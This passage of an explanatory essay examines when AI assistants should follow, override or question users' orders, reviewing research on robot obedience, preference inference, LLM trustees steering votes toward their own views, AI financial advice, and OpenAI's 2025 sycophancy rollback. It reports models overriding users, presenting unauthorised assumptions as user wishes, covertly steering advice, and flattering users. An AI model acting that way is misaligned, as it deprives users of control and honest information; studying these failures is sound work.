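These results assume that her mistakes are random slips, but many financial mistakes are habits. With β at £5, the chance of ordering balance matching by mistake for twenty-four months in a row is about one in a billion billion. A robot that relied on the formula would conclude that she likes balance matching, as long as its list of features included a reason she might, and would keep copying the habit. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors don't really follow the formula.

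### When the list of goals is too short

A robot can also fail by disobeying an order that was right. In the simulations, this happened when the robot's list of features left out things the person cared about. Δ could then become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient at first, but it still reached the maximum advantage in the end.

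A missing feature causes trouble in the case of the woman with $3,000 on each of two cards. Suppose her assistant considers three ways to divide her $600 and judges them by only one feature, next month's interest. Compared with the even split, sending $540 to the 24% card saves her $2.40 next month, and sending only $60 there costs her $2.40. The $540 plan is best if she wants to pay less interest, and the $60 plan is best if she wants to pay more. The even split is never best, so the assistant won't choose it however often she orders it, unless it decides that interest doesn't matter to her at all.

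Adding a second feature, whether the payment keeps her promise to her sister, solves the problem. The even split is now the best plan if she values keeping the promise at more than $2.40 a month, and the assistant can learn from her orders that she does.

Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the weights. A *maximum likelihood* estimate uses whichever weights make her orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using it will obey her first order if any weights could make that order the best one. A robot that starts with beliefs about what people usually want may overrule her immediately. A good reason to prefer the simpler maximum likelihood method is that the robot behaves the same whatever value of β its designers assumed, whereas the theoretically optimal robot can go wrong if that value is incorrect.

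Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is too short. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, but checks each time whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing something and should go on obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were. A financial assistant could similarly watch a new user's payments for a while before suggesting changes. If many of them make no sense to it, it has probably misunderstood her.

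They conclude that designers should eventually build robots that decide when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" until the robots' models of people are much better.

### Follow, act or ask

The robot in this model can't ask questions. An invented example, a fuller version of the earlier calculation for the woman with two cards, shows how much difference that makes. A user has been balance matching, and her assistant could save her £7.60 next month by paying the highest rate first. Let *q* be the probability that her split is a mistake, meaning that she would drop it if she saw both totals. Otherwise she has a reason that the assistant can't see, and changing the payment costs her *L*. A question costs her *c* in time and attention. If her answers are always right, the average gains in pounds are:

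- follow her split: 0
- act on the rule: 7.6*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*
- ask her: 7.6*q* − *c*

With *q* at 0.8, *L* at £20 and *c* at £1, following gains nothing, acting gains £2.08 and asking gains £5.08. Asking captures the whole saving when she has made a mistake and avoids the £20 loss when she hasn't. Other values of *q* give different winners:

| Chance of a mistake (*q*) | Follow | Act | Ask | Best |
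|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0 | −£17.24 | −£0.24 | Follow |
| 50% | £0 | −£6.20 | £2.80 | Ask |
| 80% | £0 | £2.08 | £5.08 | Ask |
| 97% | £0 | £6.77 | £6.37 | Act |

Asking is better than following when *c* is less than 7.6*q*, and better than acting when *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*L*. Here, asking is best whenever *q* is between about 13% and 95%, so the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of *q* to know that it should ask.

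If a question cost more than about £5.50, asking would never be best. The assistant should then follow her split if *q* is below 72% and act if it is above. A smaller *L* favours acting. If she could easily undo the change, so that a wrong one cost her only £2, asking would be best when *q* is between 13% and 50%, and acting would be best above 50%.

She may also answer wrongly because she misreads the question. Suppose this is equally likely whether or not her split is a mistake. With *q* at 0.8, asking is still better than acting unless she answers wrongly about 30% of the time or more. One answer can also cover several months of payments, which further reduces the burden of asking.

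The formula treats disobedience as just another loss to weigh. If she has explicitly ordered the split, acting would override her, and *L* would have to include what she loses when she can no longer rely on the assistant to do as she says. That loss is hard to estimate, and agency law doesn't let a human agent disobey on the basis of such a tradeoff.

### Why the chance of a mistake is hard to know

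An assistant might try to estimate *q* from the user's past payments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person with two parts. A *reward function*, *R*, represents what she wants, and a *planner*, *p*, turns what she wants into behaviour, with all her biases and errors. Her behaviour, π, is the result:

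*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. At the extreme, a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted. A user who always splits her payments evenly could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To pay little interest | She never compares the rates and splits evenly |
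| An even split | She always picks what she wants most |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |
| Anything except an even split | She always picks what she wants least |

All four predict the same payments, but *q* is 1 if the first is true and 0 if the second is. More data wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the machine knows what she would do in every situation. Even her response to a jump in one card's rate is evidence only if the assistant assumes that she noticed the jump and that people who care about interest usually react when they notice one, and her payments can't confirm those assumptions.

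When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. The last three descriptions in the table need hardly any more code than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. They show that reversing both her wants and her way of choosing gives a theory of about the same length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

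They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who decides to stay in a hand against Bob. She might want to win money and think her cards are better. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think his are better. Her move is the same either way, but someone who could see how she reached her decision might tell which explanation was right.

An assistant can't observe its user's reasons directly, but it can ask for them. To rely on her answers, it has to assume that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They call the assumptions needed to infer values from such evidence *normative assumptions*, and think people must share many of them because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

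Estimating *q* can therefore still be useful, despite the proof. If we assume that people who knew what balance matching cost would do less of it as the cost rose, the UK card data suggest a high *q* for a typical borrower. Language models learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour, so they probably absorb many normative assumptions. But their developers didn't choose those assumptions one by one, and may not know what they are.

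### Which preferences should count

The definition of *q* counts a choice as a mistake if the user would drop it after seeing both totals, which assumes that her reflective preference is the right standard. People who work on *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values, disagree about whether it is.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible standards: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. He grants that data on revealed preferences are available and that a machine can respond to them quickly. But people's past choices show little about what they would want in rare situations such as emergencies. For example, a user who has never lost her job has not shown how she would want her debts handled if she did.

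His deeper objection is that it isn't clear why revealed preferences should have authority. People choose things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or a strong preference for immediate rewards. Some want to hurt others or control how they live. People also adapt their preferences to what they have. A borrower whom banks have always turned down may stop looking for cheaper credit, and an assistant that learned from her record would leave her paying 49.5%.

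In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that a person's choices reflect her values along with everything else that affects her behaviour. A record of her choices would look the same whether she put work ahead of her friends out of ambition or under pressure.

Past choices can still be a good way to tell a machine what someone wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave AI agents either a person's past choices or her written instructions. Choices conveyed preferences better for about half of the participants, instructions did for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Choices did better mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. This supports using past choices as evidence, but it doesn't answer Gabriel's objection, because a machine can accurately learn a bad habit.

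Informed preferences, which are close to what economists and philosophers call reflective preferences, avoid many of these problems. But Gabriel notes that to find them, a machine has to apply a "corrective lens" to what it observes, so it no longer just follows the evidence. A well-informed and logical person can also still want to hurt herself or others. He thinks a machine should instead follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection. These could combine a person's instructions with limits that protect her and others.

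### How far to extrapolate

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already worked out an ambitious version of informed preferences. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is still for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

Extrapolating someone's volition becomes less reliable the further it moves from his actual decision, and Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, his present self couldn't understand the conclusion. A user who would switch plans as soon as she saw both totals is a short-distance case. One who would break her promise to her sister only after years of studying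 philosophy is at least a medium-distance case.

Yudkowsky was designing a goal for an AI far more powerful than people. The AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He is much more cautious about ordinary dealings between people. There, he advises a helper not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too keen to run each other's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

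He doesn't extend this rule to a very powerful machine. He wouldn't consider it helping Fred if a genie explained that a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. A card payment is much closer to the ordinary case, since a bad one costs a few pounds and the user can change the next one.

He also suggests that predictions about what people would want justify preventing something more readily than actively doing something, because such predictions quickly become uncertain. This applies at either scale. By the same reasoning, an assistant that suspects its user will regret a payment has a better case for warning her than for sending the money elsewhere.

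### Norms for an assistant's role

A user's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more, are most useful when she changes her mind because she has learned something. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that informed preferences don't help when someone's values change. Suppose a user who has always wanted to retire early has a child and decides she would rather work longer and spend more now. She is no better informed than before, so her informed preferences don't tell the assistant which plan to follow. If the assistant simply serves her current preferences, it may also have an incentive to shift them towards something easier to satisfy.

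Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role. A general assistant should do what a good assistant does, and all the groups it affects should help decide what that is. The researchers suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, and admits that some options can't be ranked. When the user faces a hard choice between such options, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which is best. It also lets her values change without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests.

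They argue that developers already work partly this way. Many language models learn from people who compare pairs of answers. Developers usually ask these people which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like for themselves, so the models learn a standard for good answers more than anyone's personal preferences.

This approach has the advantage that people can discuss and test a public standard before an assistant handles anyone's money. Agency law is such a standard, and courts have refined it through centuries of cases. But "be a good assistant" doesn't settle whether a good assistant would correct an even split. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also write that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. An assistant could cite that idea to justify overriding her, so the standard has to specify who decides when her values and her request conflict.

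### Asking at the time and afterwards

Several recent proposals try to build reflection into a system. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built one that first shows a user examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks what she thinks of them. A language model then guesses which features she is judging by and suggests others she might consider. After she responds, the system asks her about the case that is hardest for it to predict.

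They tested it with 30 people, who judged whether an agent on a simulated farm behaved respectfully or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. The system predicted their judgements 9–12% more accurately than a similar one without the reflective conversation. But participants made those judgements after the conversation, so the conversation may have influenced the views the system predicted. The method still suits the problem of missing features, because it asks the user about considerations the machine might have left out.

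Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on how people judge the outcome later. One of their requirements, *reflective endorsement*, is:

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here, τ is everything that happened while the person used the system, θ_T is what she wants at the end, and *D* measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. The system passes if her dissatisfaction does not exceed a limit, ε. An assistant that paid her highest-rate debt first for a year would fail if she then strongly wished it had kept the even split.

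A system could pass this test by changing what she wants, so Kanwal and Tran also limit how much, and how fast, it may shift her preferences compared with some baseline, such as what would have happened if it had interfered as little as possible. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. They admit that choosing the baseline and how to measure dissatisfaction involves value judgements, and they haven't tested the framework on users.

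*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people about a decision both when they make it and after they have seen its results. An assistant could ask a user to approve a new payment plan, then check three months later whether it has caused trouble. She might then say that it upset her sister, which the assistant would not have learned from her initial approval.

### Whose values fill the gaps

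Critics of reflective preferences object that a machine claiming to serve them could substitute its own values, or those of the company that built it. It could label choices reflective or uninformed according to whether they fit those values. Edelman and colleagues make a version of this objection when they ask what counts as "full information", since that can't be determined from the user's preferences. A designer who thought only financial facts were relevant would show her the interest totals and never mention her sister.

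In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names three related problems. The first is circularity, because choosing the right way to idealise someone already requires values. The second is indeterminacy, because different ways of idealising someone may give different answers. A user might keep the even split after talking to her sister but drop it after a week with a financial planner. The third is passivity, because treating the user's future conclusions as something to discover overlooks that she has to decide what to care about.

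Yudkowsky replies in *What I Think, If Not Why* that designers should give the machine a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection, rather than put their own values into it. He adds that some of his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. His proposal moves the problem to the choice of procedure, which designers still have to make.

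A stronger reply is that following past choices isn't neutral either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that inferring what someone wants always requires assumptions that can't be learned from her behaviour. An assistant that treats every past payment as a preference assumes that she makes no systematic mistakes, and she is harmed if that is wrong. Developers can't avoid making an assumption of this kind, but they can publish it and let users correct it.

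Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that if a robot can serve an irrational person better by sometimes disobeying her, it might serve her better still by taking control away from her. In the model by Milli and colleagues, only the value of her goals prevents this, so the weights would have to include how much she cares about deciding for herself.

An assistant can guard against much of this by treating its view of her reflective preference as a prediction that she can prove wrong. If it expects her to switch plans once she sees both totals, it can show them to her. If she still keeps the even split, the prediction was wrong, and the assistant should lower its estimate of *q*. If it instead counted her refusal as another mistake, it could never learn that it was wrong about her.

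## Experiments in which AI systems advise or decide for people

The formal models of obedience describe a machine that learns a person's goals from her orders. A language model already has default answers from its training to questions about debt, diet and politics, and these can affect what it recommends or decides for someone else. Several recent experiments measure the size of this effect.

### Delegates and trustees

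In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that he would not simply vote as they wished. He said a representative owes people his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Political theorists would call him a trustee rather than a delegate. James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution, gave a reason to be wary of trustees when he wrote that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

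A delegate would send $300 to each of the woman's two cards, because that is what she would do. A trustee would work out what was best for her and probably send $540 to the 24% card.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models act as both delegates and trustees in simulated votes. GPT-4o first generated 100 fictional American voters, each with a biography that gave details such as job, income, religion and party. The researchers then chose 15 policy issues. Experts largely agree on five (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination) but not on the other ten, which include immigration, abortion and the minimum wage.

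As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores for each outcome:

benefit = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The trustee voted yes if passing the policy had a higher total than not passing it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the short term counts.

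One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and cares for her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. When the short-term score has a weight (α) of 0.8, no wins by 70 to 58. When α is 0.2, yes wins by 67 to 55. Whoever sets α therefore decides the trustee's vote, which changes from yes to no as α rises above 0.5.

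In another version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, and each period counted for a fixed fraction, δ, of the one before:

benefit = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δ⁵u₅

If δ is 1, all thirty years count equally. If δ is 0.5, the last five years count 1/32 as much as the first five.

### Where the trustees' votes went

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On the ten contested issues, the trustees' votes matched this default view more often than the delegates' votes did. The trustee figures below come from settings that gave most weight to the long term.

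| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The votes of people who disagreed with the models changed most. Among Republicans, agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% to 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. The gap between the parties shrank from 73 points to 24, although the biographies had not changed. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

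On the five issues where experts agree, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception on tariffs. As a trustee, it voted for higher tariffs 97% of the time, but when the question was reversed it voted for low tariffs 100% of the time, so its benefit scores on that issue meant very little.

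The models' defaults already matched the experts on nearly all the statements about those five issues, so moving towards the experts also meant moving towards the default. The experiment therefore can't establish that a trustee follows the evidence where there is some and its own opinion elsewhere, or show what a trustee would do if its default were wrong.

The drift probably occurs because a model has to draw on its general beliefs about what immigration does to score how much a voter would gain from more of it, and those beliefs also produce its default view. The same would happen with money. A model's general belief that people should pay off the debt with the highest interest rate first is correct, so a drift towards it would save most users interest. There is no similar support for a general belief about how much people should save or what a promise to a sister is worth.

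The scores can also leave out what a person cares about. Another invented voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it gave yes a higher score than no in both the short and the long term, so it would have voted yes at any value of α. It explained that she would receive the money and didn't mention her belief in self-reliance.

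Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that, because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well. The models are also several generations old. The two larger ones showed the bigger shifts, but that is little evidence about models released since. The concern is still current, though. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) argues that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions.

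### Learning from choices or from instructions

An assistant that decides for someone has to know what she would do, which it can learn from her past choices or from what she writes. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, compares the two using lotteries. In the experiment, 267 US adults picked one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had good reason to take care, since an agent's choices could determine their bonus. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's 13 choices, and another received the person's instructions. Both then predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs.

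The agent given past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%, a difference of less than half a question in 13. An agent given no information about the person predicted 65%, so most of the accuracy came from predicting what people in general tend to choose. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions, but not if they came from pairs in which one lottery was plainly better.

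Most people wrote very little, an average of 239 characters. Claude's descriptions, written from each person's 13 choices, averaged 1,546 characters, and an agent that used them scored 73%. The preferences could therefore be put into words, with help. A financial assistant could draft a similar description from its user's payments, such as "You split repayments evenly, whatever the interest rate", and ask her to correct anything that isn't what she wants.

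People were poor judges of which agent knew them better. Among those for whom the two agents' scores differed, 56% chose the better-scoring agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Letting users choose how an assistant learns about them may give them a sense of control, but it wouldn't reliably lead them to the more accurate assistant.

All these scores measure how well an agent matches the person, errors included. Some of the lotteries tested for a well-known inconsistency. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so under the standard theory of rational choice the person's preference shouldn't change. Three-quarters of the participants reversed themselves at least once in this or a related way. An agent that predicted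 every reversal would get a perfect score, and so would one that sent $300 to each of the woman's cards every month without ever mentioning the $87.

The two agents disagreed in about a quarter of cases. When given both kinds of evidence in these cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4, which Ellis and Huang tested separately, did so 49% of the time. If a user writes that she wants to clear her debts cheaply but has always split her payments evenly, the plan she gets may depend on which company's model her assistant runs on.

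### Advice measured against a theory

A trustee's advice has to be good for the person, so matching is the wrong test for it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' advice with *life-cycle theory*, economists' standard account of how people should handle money over a lifetime. In that theory, people save while they work and spend the savings in retirement to keep their spending fairly steady. They also hold less of their wealth in shares as they age.

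About 1,000 US adults each wrote three messages to an AI adviser, describing their finances, asking how much to spend in the coming year, and asking how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, with pay rises, job losses and stock market swings. For each simulated year, they took the messages of a respondent of similar age, income and job status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent the result to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulated person followed them exactly.

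In one case, the simulated person was 22, earned $29,480 and had no savings. GPT-5.2 recommended building an emergency fund, paying off high-interest debt before investing, saving 15–30% of income, and buying low-cost, diversified funds. The second model turned this advice into a decision to save $6,633, or 22.5% of her income.

Following such advice would bring most respondents closer to the theory. A third of them owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Over 99% of the simulated people came to own shares, nearly all had a substantial reserve by age 30, and the proportion of their wealth in shares fell after 45. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

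The advice often went beyond the question. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money easy to access, but 83% of replies did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 3.6% of the messages and 59% of the replies. In MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), Choukhmane calls the good results surprising, because such models could easily have ended up reinforcing bad habits or "telling people what they want to hear". That worry is reasonable, since companies train the models partly on users' approval.

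Mentioning an emergency fund unasked is a mild form of trusteeship, since the user can ignore the suggestion. But the models also encouraged heavy saving, which few users had requested. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that GPT-5.2's advice would suit a person who valued each year's well-being 4.4% more than the previous year's. Such a person would value well-being thirty years from now about 3.6 times as much as well-being today, which is the opposite of present bias. A wish to leave money to heirs could justify so much saving, but hardly any users mentioned one. The researchers suggest that the advice may instead work as a kind of paternalism, or as a commitment device for people who would otherwise save too little.

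That would be easier to defend if the advice let people use their savings when they needed them. When a simulated person lost her job, her income and spending both fell by about half, even though she had savings for this situation. People also drew down their wealth in retirement more slowly than the theory recommends. Much of the advice followed round-number rules, with about 30% of the recommended saving rates being multiples of 10%.

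The questions were part of the problem. The researchers also wrote a detailed prompt that gave the person's finances, expected investment returns and tax rules, and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss, people spent more of their savings in retirement, and the patience implied by the advice dropped to a normal level. Few users would write such a prompt, but an assistant with access to their accounts could supply many of the facts.

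The advice also varied with who had written the messages, even when the simulated people had identical incomes and luck:

| Whose messages the model received | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low rather than high financial literacy | 4.1% less | Lower share of risky investments |
| People who had never asked AI for financial advice, rather than those who had | 5.7% less | Lower saving |
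| Women rather than men | 4.1% less | Lower share of risky investments |

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended risky investments came from what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the added sentence. That sentence had a small effect, about half a percentage point of the portfolio. The advice might have reflected a reasonable guess about tolerance for risk or a stereotype from the model's training data. Either way, the user hadn't said she wanted less risk, and an assistant could have asked.

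A simulation in which everyone obeys can't show how real users would respond to the advice. The simulated people also couldn't borrow, so the study doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 would manage someone's credit cards, although the model recommended paying off expensive debt first in the example. Agreement with life-cycle theory is only as good a standard as the theory's assumptions about what people want. A user who would rather spend heavily while her children are young might reasonably reject advice that scores well.

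### Preferences that the user hasn't settled

An assistant can also make a mistake by treating an open question as settled. Suppose a user ranks four goals in order of importance: pay little interest, keep her promise to her sister, hold $500 in cash, and have fewer cards. One plan achieves the first and fourth goals, and another achieves the second and third. Her ranking doesn't determine which plan she would prefer, because it doesn't show how much more she cares about one goal than the next.

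*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model on questions of this kind about abstract ranked lists. The models answered almost perfectly when the ranking determined the answer. When it didn't, they nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. In 70% to 100% of the unanswerable comparisons, depending on the model, they did so without stating that they were making an assumption.

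For the user with four goals, a model with this habit would choose the plan that saves interest but breaks her promise, and would reply as if she had asked for it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that agents may take actions that users haven't authorised and present them as what the users want.

The remedies tested helped only partly. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer option made the models choose it more often, but on some questions Claude then chose it even when the answer was clear. Letting the models write and run code eliminated the mistakes caused by long lists, but every answer they gave this way to the unanswerable bundle comparisons was wrong, because they wrote their assumption into the program. Even explicit instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably solve the problem.

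The study used invented lists with dozens of items, whereas a real user's goals come with explanations. Those explanations could help a model see what she hasn't decided, but they could also make a wrong guess sound more convincing. An assistant's provider could reduce the risk by having software, rather than the model, check whether the user has ever chosen between the two conflicting goals. If she hasn't, the assistant should ask her before it moves any money.

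### What people would hand over

Users may not want to answer many such questions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent considered one task from each area and said how much of it an AI should do if it could do everything.

On personal finance, 17.0% would hand over the entire task, 18.7% would hand over none of it, and the rest wanted something in between. People were more willing to delegate travel, where 21.1% would hand over everything and 10.4% nothing, and much less willing to delegate mental health and emotional support. Because opinion on finance is so divided, any fixed level of AI independence would suit many users badly.

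People wanted the agent to do more if they trusted it more or expected it to save them money. Respondents worried most about privacy in personal finance and mental health, and equally in both. But once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors, people with greater privacy concerns were no less willing to delegate. The median respondent would pay $5 a month for an agent to do a personal finance task. The woman with two cards needs eleven months to clear her debts, so at that price the agent would cost her $55, most of the $87 she could save.

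The survey also asked people who wanted some AI involvement how the AI should do the task. About two-thirds of the usable answers included a request for help or suggestions, nearly half included a request for the AI to do the work itself, and a quarter included both. One person wanted an agent to coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep control of important decisions.

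That conclusion is plausible, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to review, approve or have the final say. People who didn't ask may have taken their final say for granted or not cared about it. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary agents. A real agent's successes or mistakes might change how much they wanted to approve. An assistant should therefore let its user set a limit above which it needs her approval, such as $200 for payments, and change it as she gains experience.

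### Clear instructions that cost the user money

The hardest case for an assistant is a user who knows what she wants and says so clearly, but chooses badly. Newer tests of AI agents come close to this case but don't quite cover it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) examines whether agents refrain from acting when they should. If an instruction is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user what she means, and the paper counts silently picking one meaning as a failure. If her requirements contradict each other, the agent should explain the conflict and ask her to resolve it. If she requests something irreversible with serious consequences, including financial ones, the agent should refuse or raise the problem before acting.

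By these criteria, if the woman with two cards had asked an agent to "handle my payments," it should check whether she wants to keep the even split. But if she had told it to split $600 evenly, her instruction would be clear and consistent, and she could change the split next month. That instruction fits none of the three descriptions, so the agent could follow it without mentioning the $87 and still meet the criteria.

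The criteria for irreversible actions also treat refusing and objecting as equally good, but they are very different when a user is risking her own money. If she tells her assistant to put $30,000 into a single drug company and it warns her and waits for her answer, the decision is still hers. If it refuses, she has to place the order elsewhere, perhaps with an app that gives no warning.

*Loyal Agents* (2026), which shares its name with the Consumer Reports project, deals with agents that receive information from parties with their own interests. Its instructions define a loyal agent as one that chooses whatever best serves the user's stated goals, preferences and constraints, and never violates her stated requirements. The agent has to evaluate outside claims, however urgent or persuasive, instead of obeying them. This is close to a delegate's role. Such an agent would protect the woman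 from a card issuer's sales pitch, but it would keep the even split if she had made that a requirement.

Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same clear instruction to split the payments while varying how much the split costs the user, say from $3 to $700. They would record whether each agent complied silently, complied and mentioned the cost, asked the user to reconsider, or overrode the user. Half of the simulated users would then explain that they had promised a sister they would split the payments. If an agent still objected as often to these users as to the others, it would not be taking their reasons into account.

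## How Anthropic and OpenAI instruct their models

Whether an assistant mentions the $87 depends largely on what its developer rewarded in training. Users' approval is an obvious thing to reward, because it is easy to collect and seems to let users judge what is good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that gave users' approval more weight in training, and it began withdrawing the update four days later.

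### Training on approval

Late in training, a model answers prompts, several *reward signals* score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

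The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery).

An invented example shows how this can happen. The woman with two cards tells a model that she splits her payments evenly and asks what it thinks. One possible reply praises her balanced approach, and another tells her that it will cost her about $87. Suppose the honest reply scores 1 for accuracy and usefulness and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.64. If approval makes up 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70, and training will favour it even though nobody at the company wanted the model to flatter users.

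OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that shorter account, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

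The problem got through partly because OpenAI used approval to test the model as well as to train it, and asking users whether they approve of a model can't reveal that it has learned to win approval. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

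Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a test that removed only the new signal, so they don't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A thumbs-up is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a past payment is. It costs nothing, and the user usually gives it before seeing the results of the advice. The woman would rate the reply about her cards within seconds but pay the $87 over eleven months.

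### What flattery does to judgement

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but flattery is common in other models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

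The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Afterwards, those given a chatbot that endorsed what they had done were 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those given one that disapproved.

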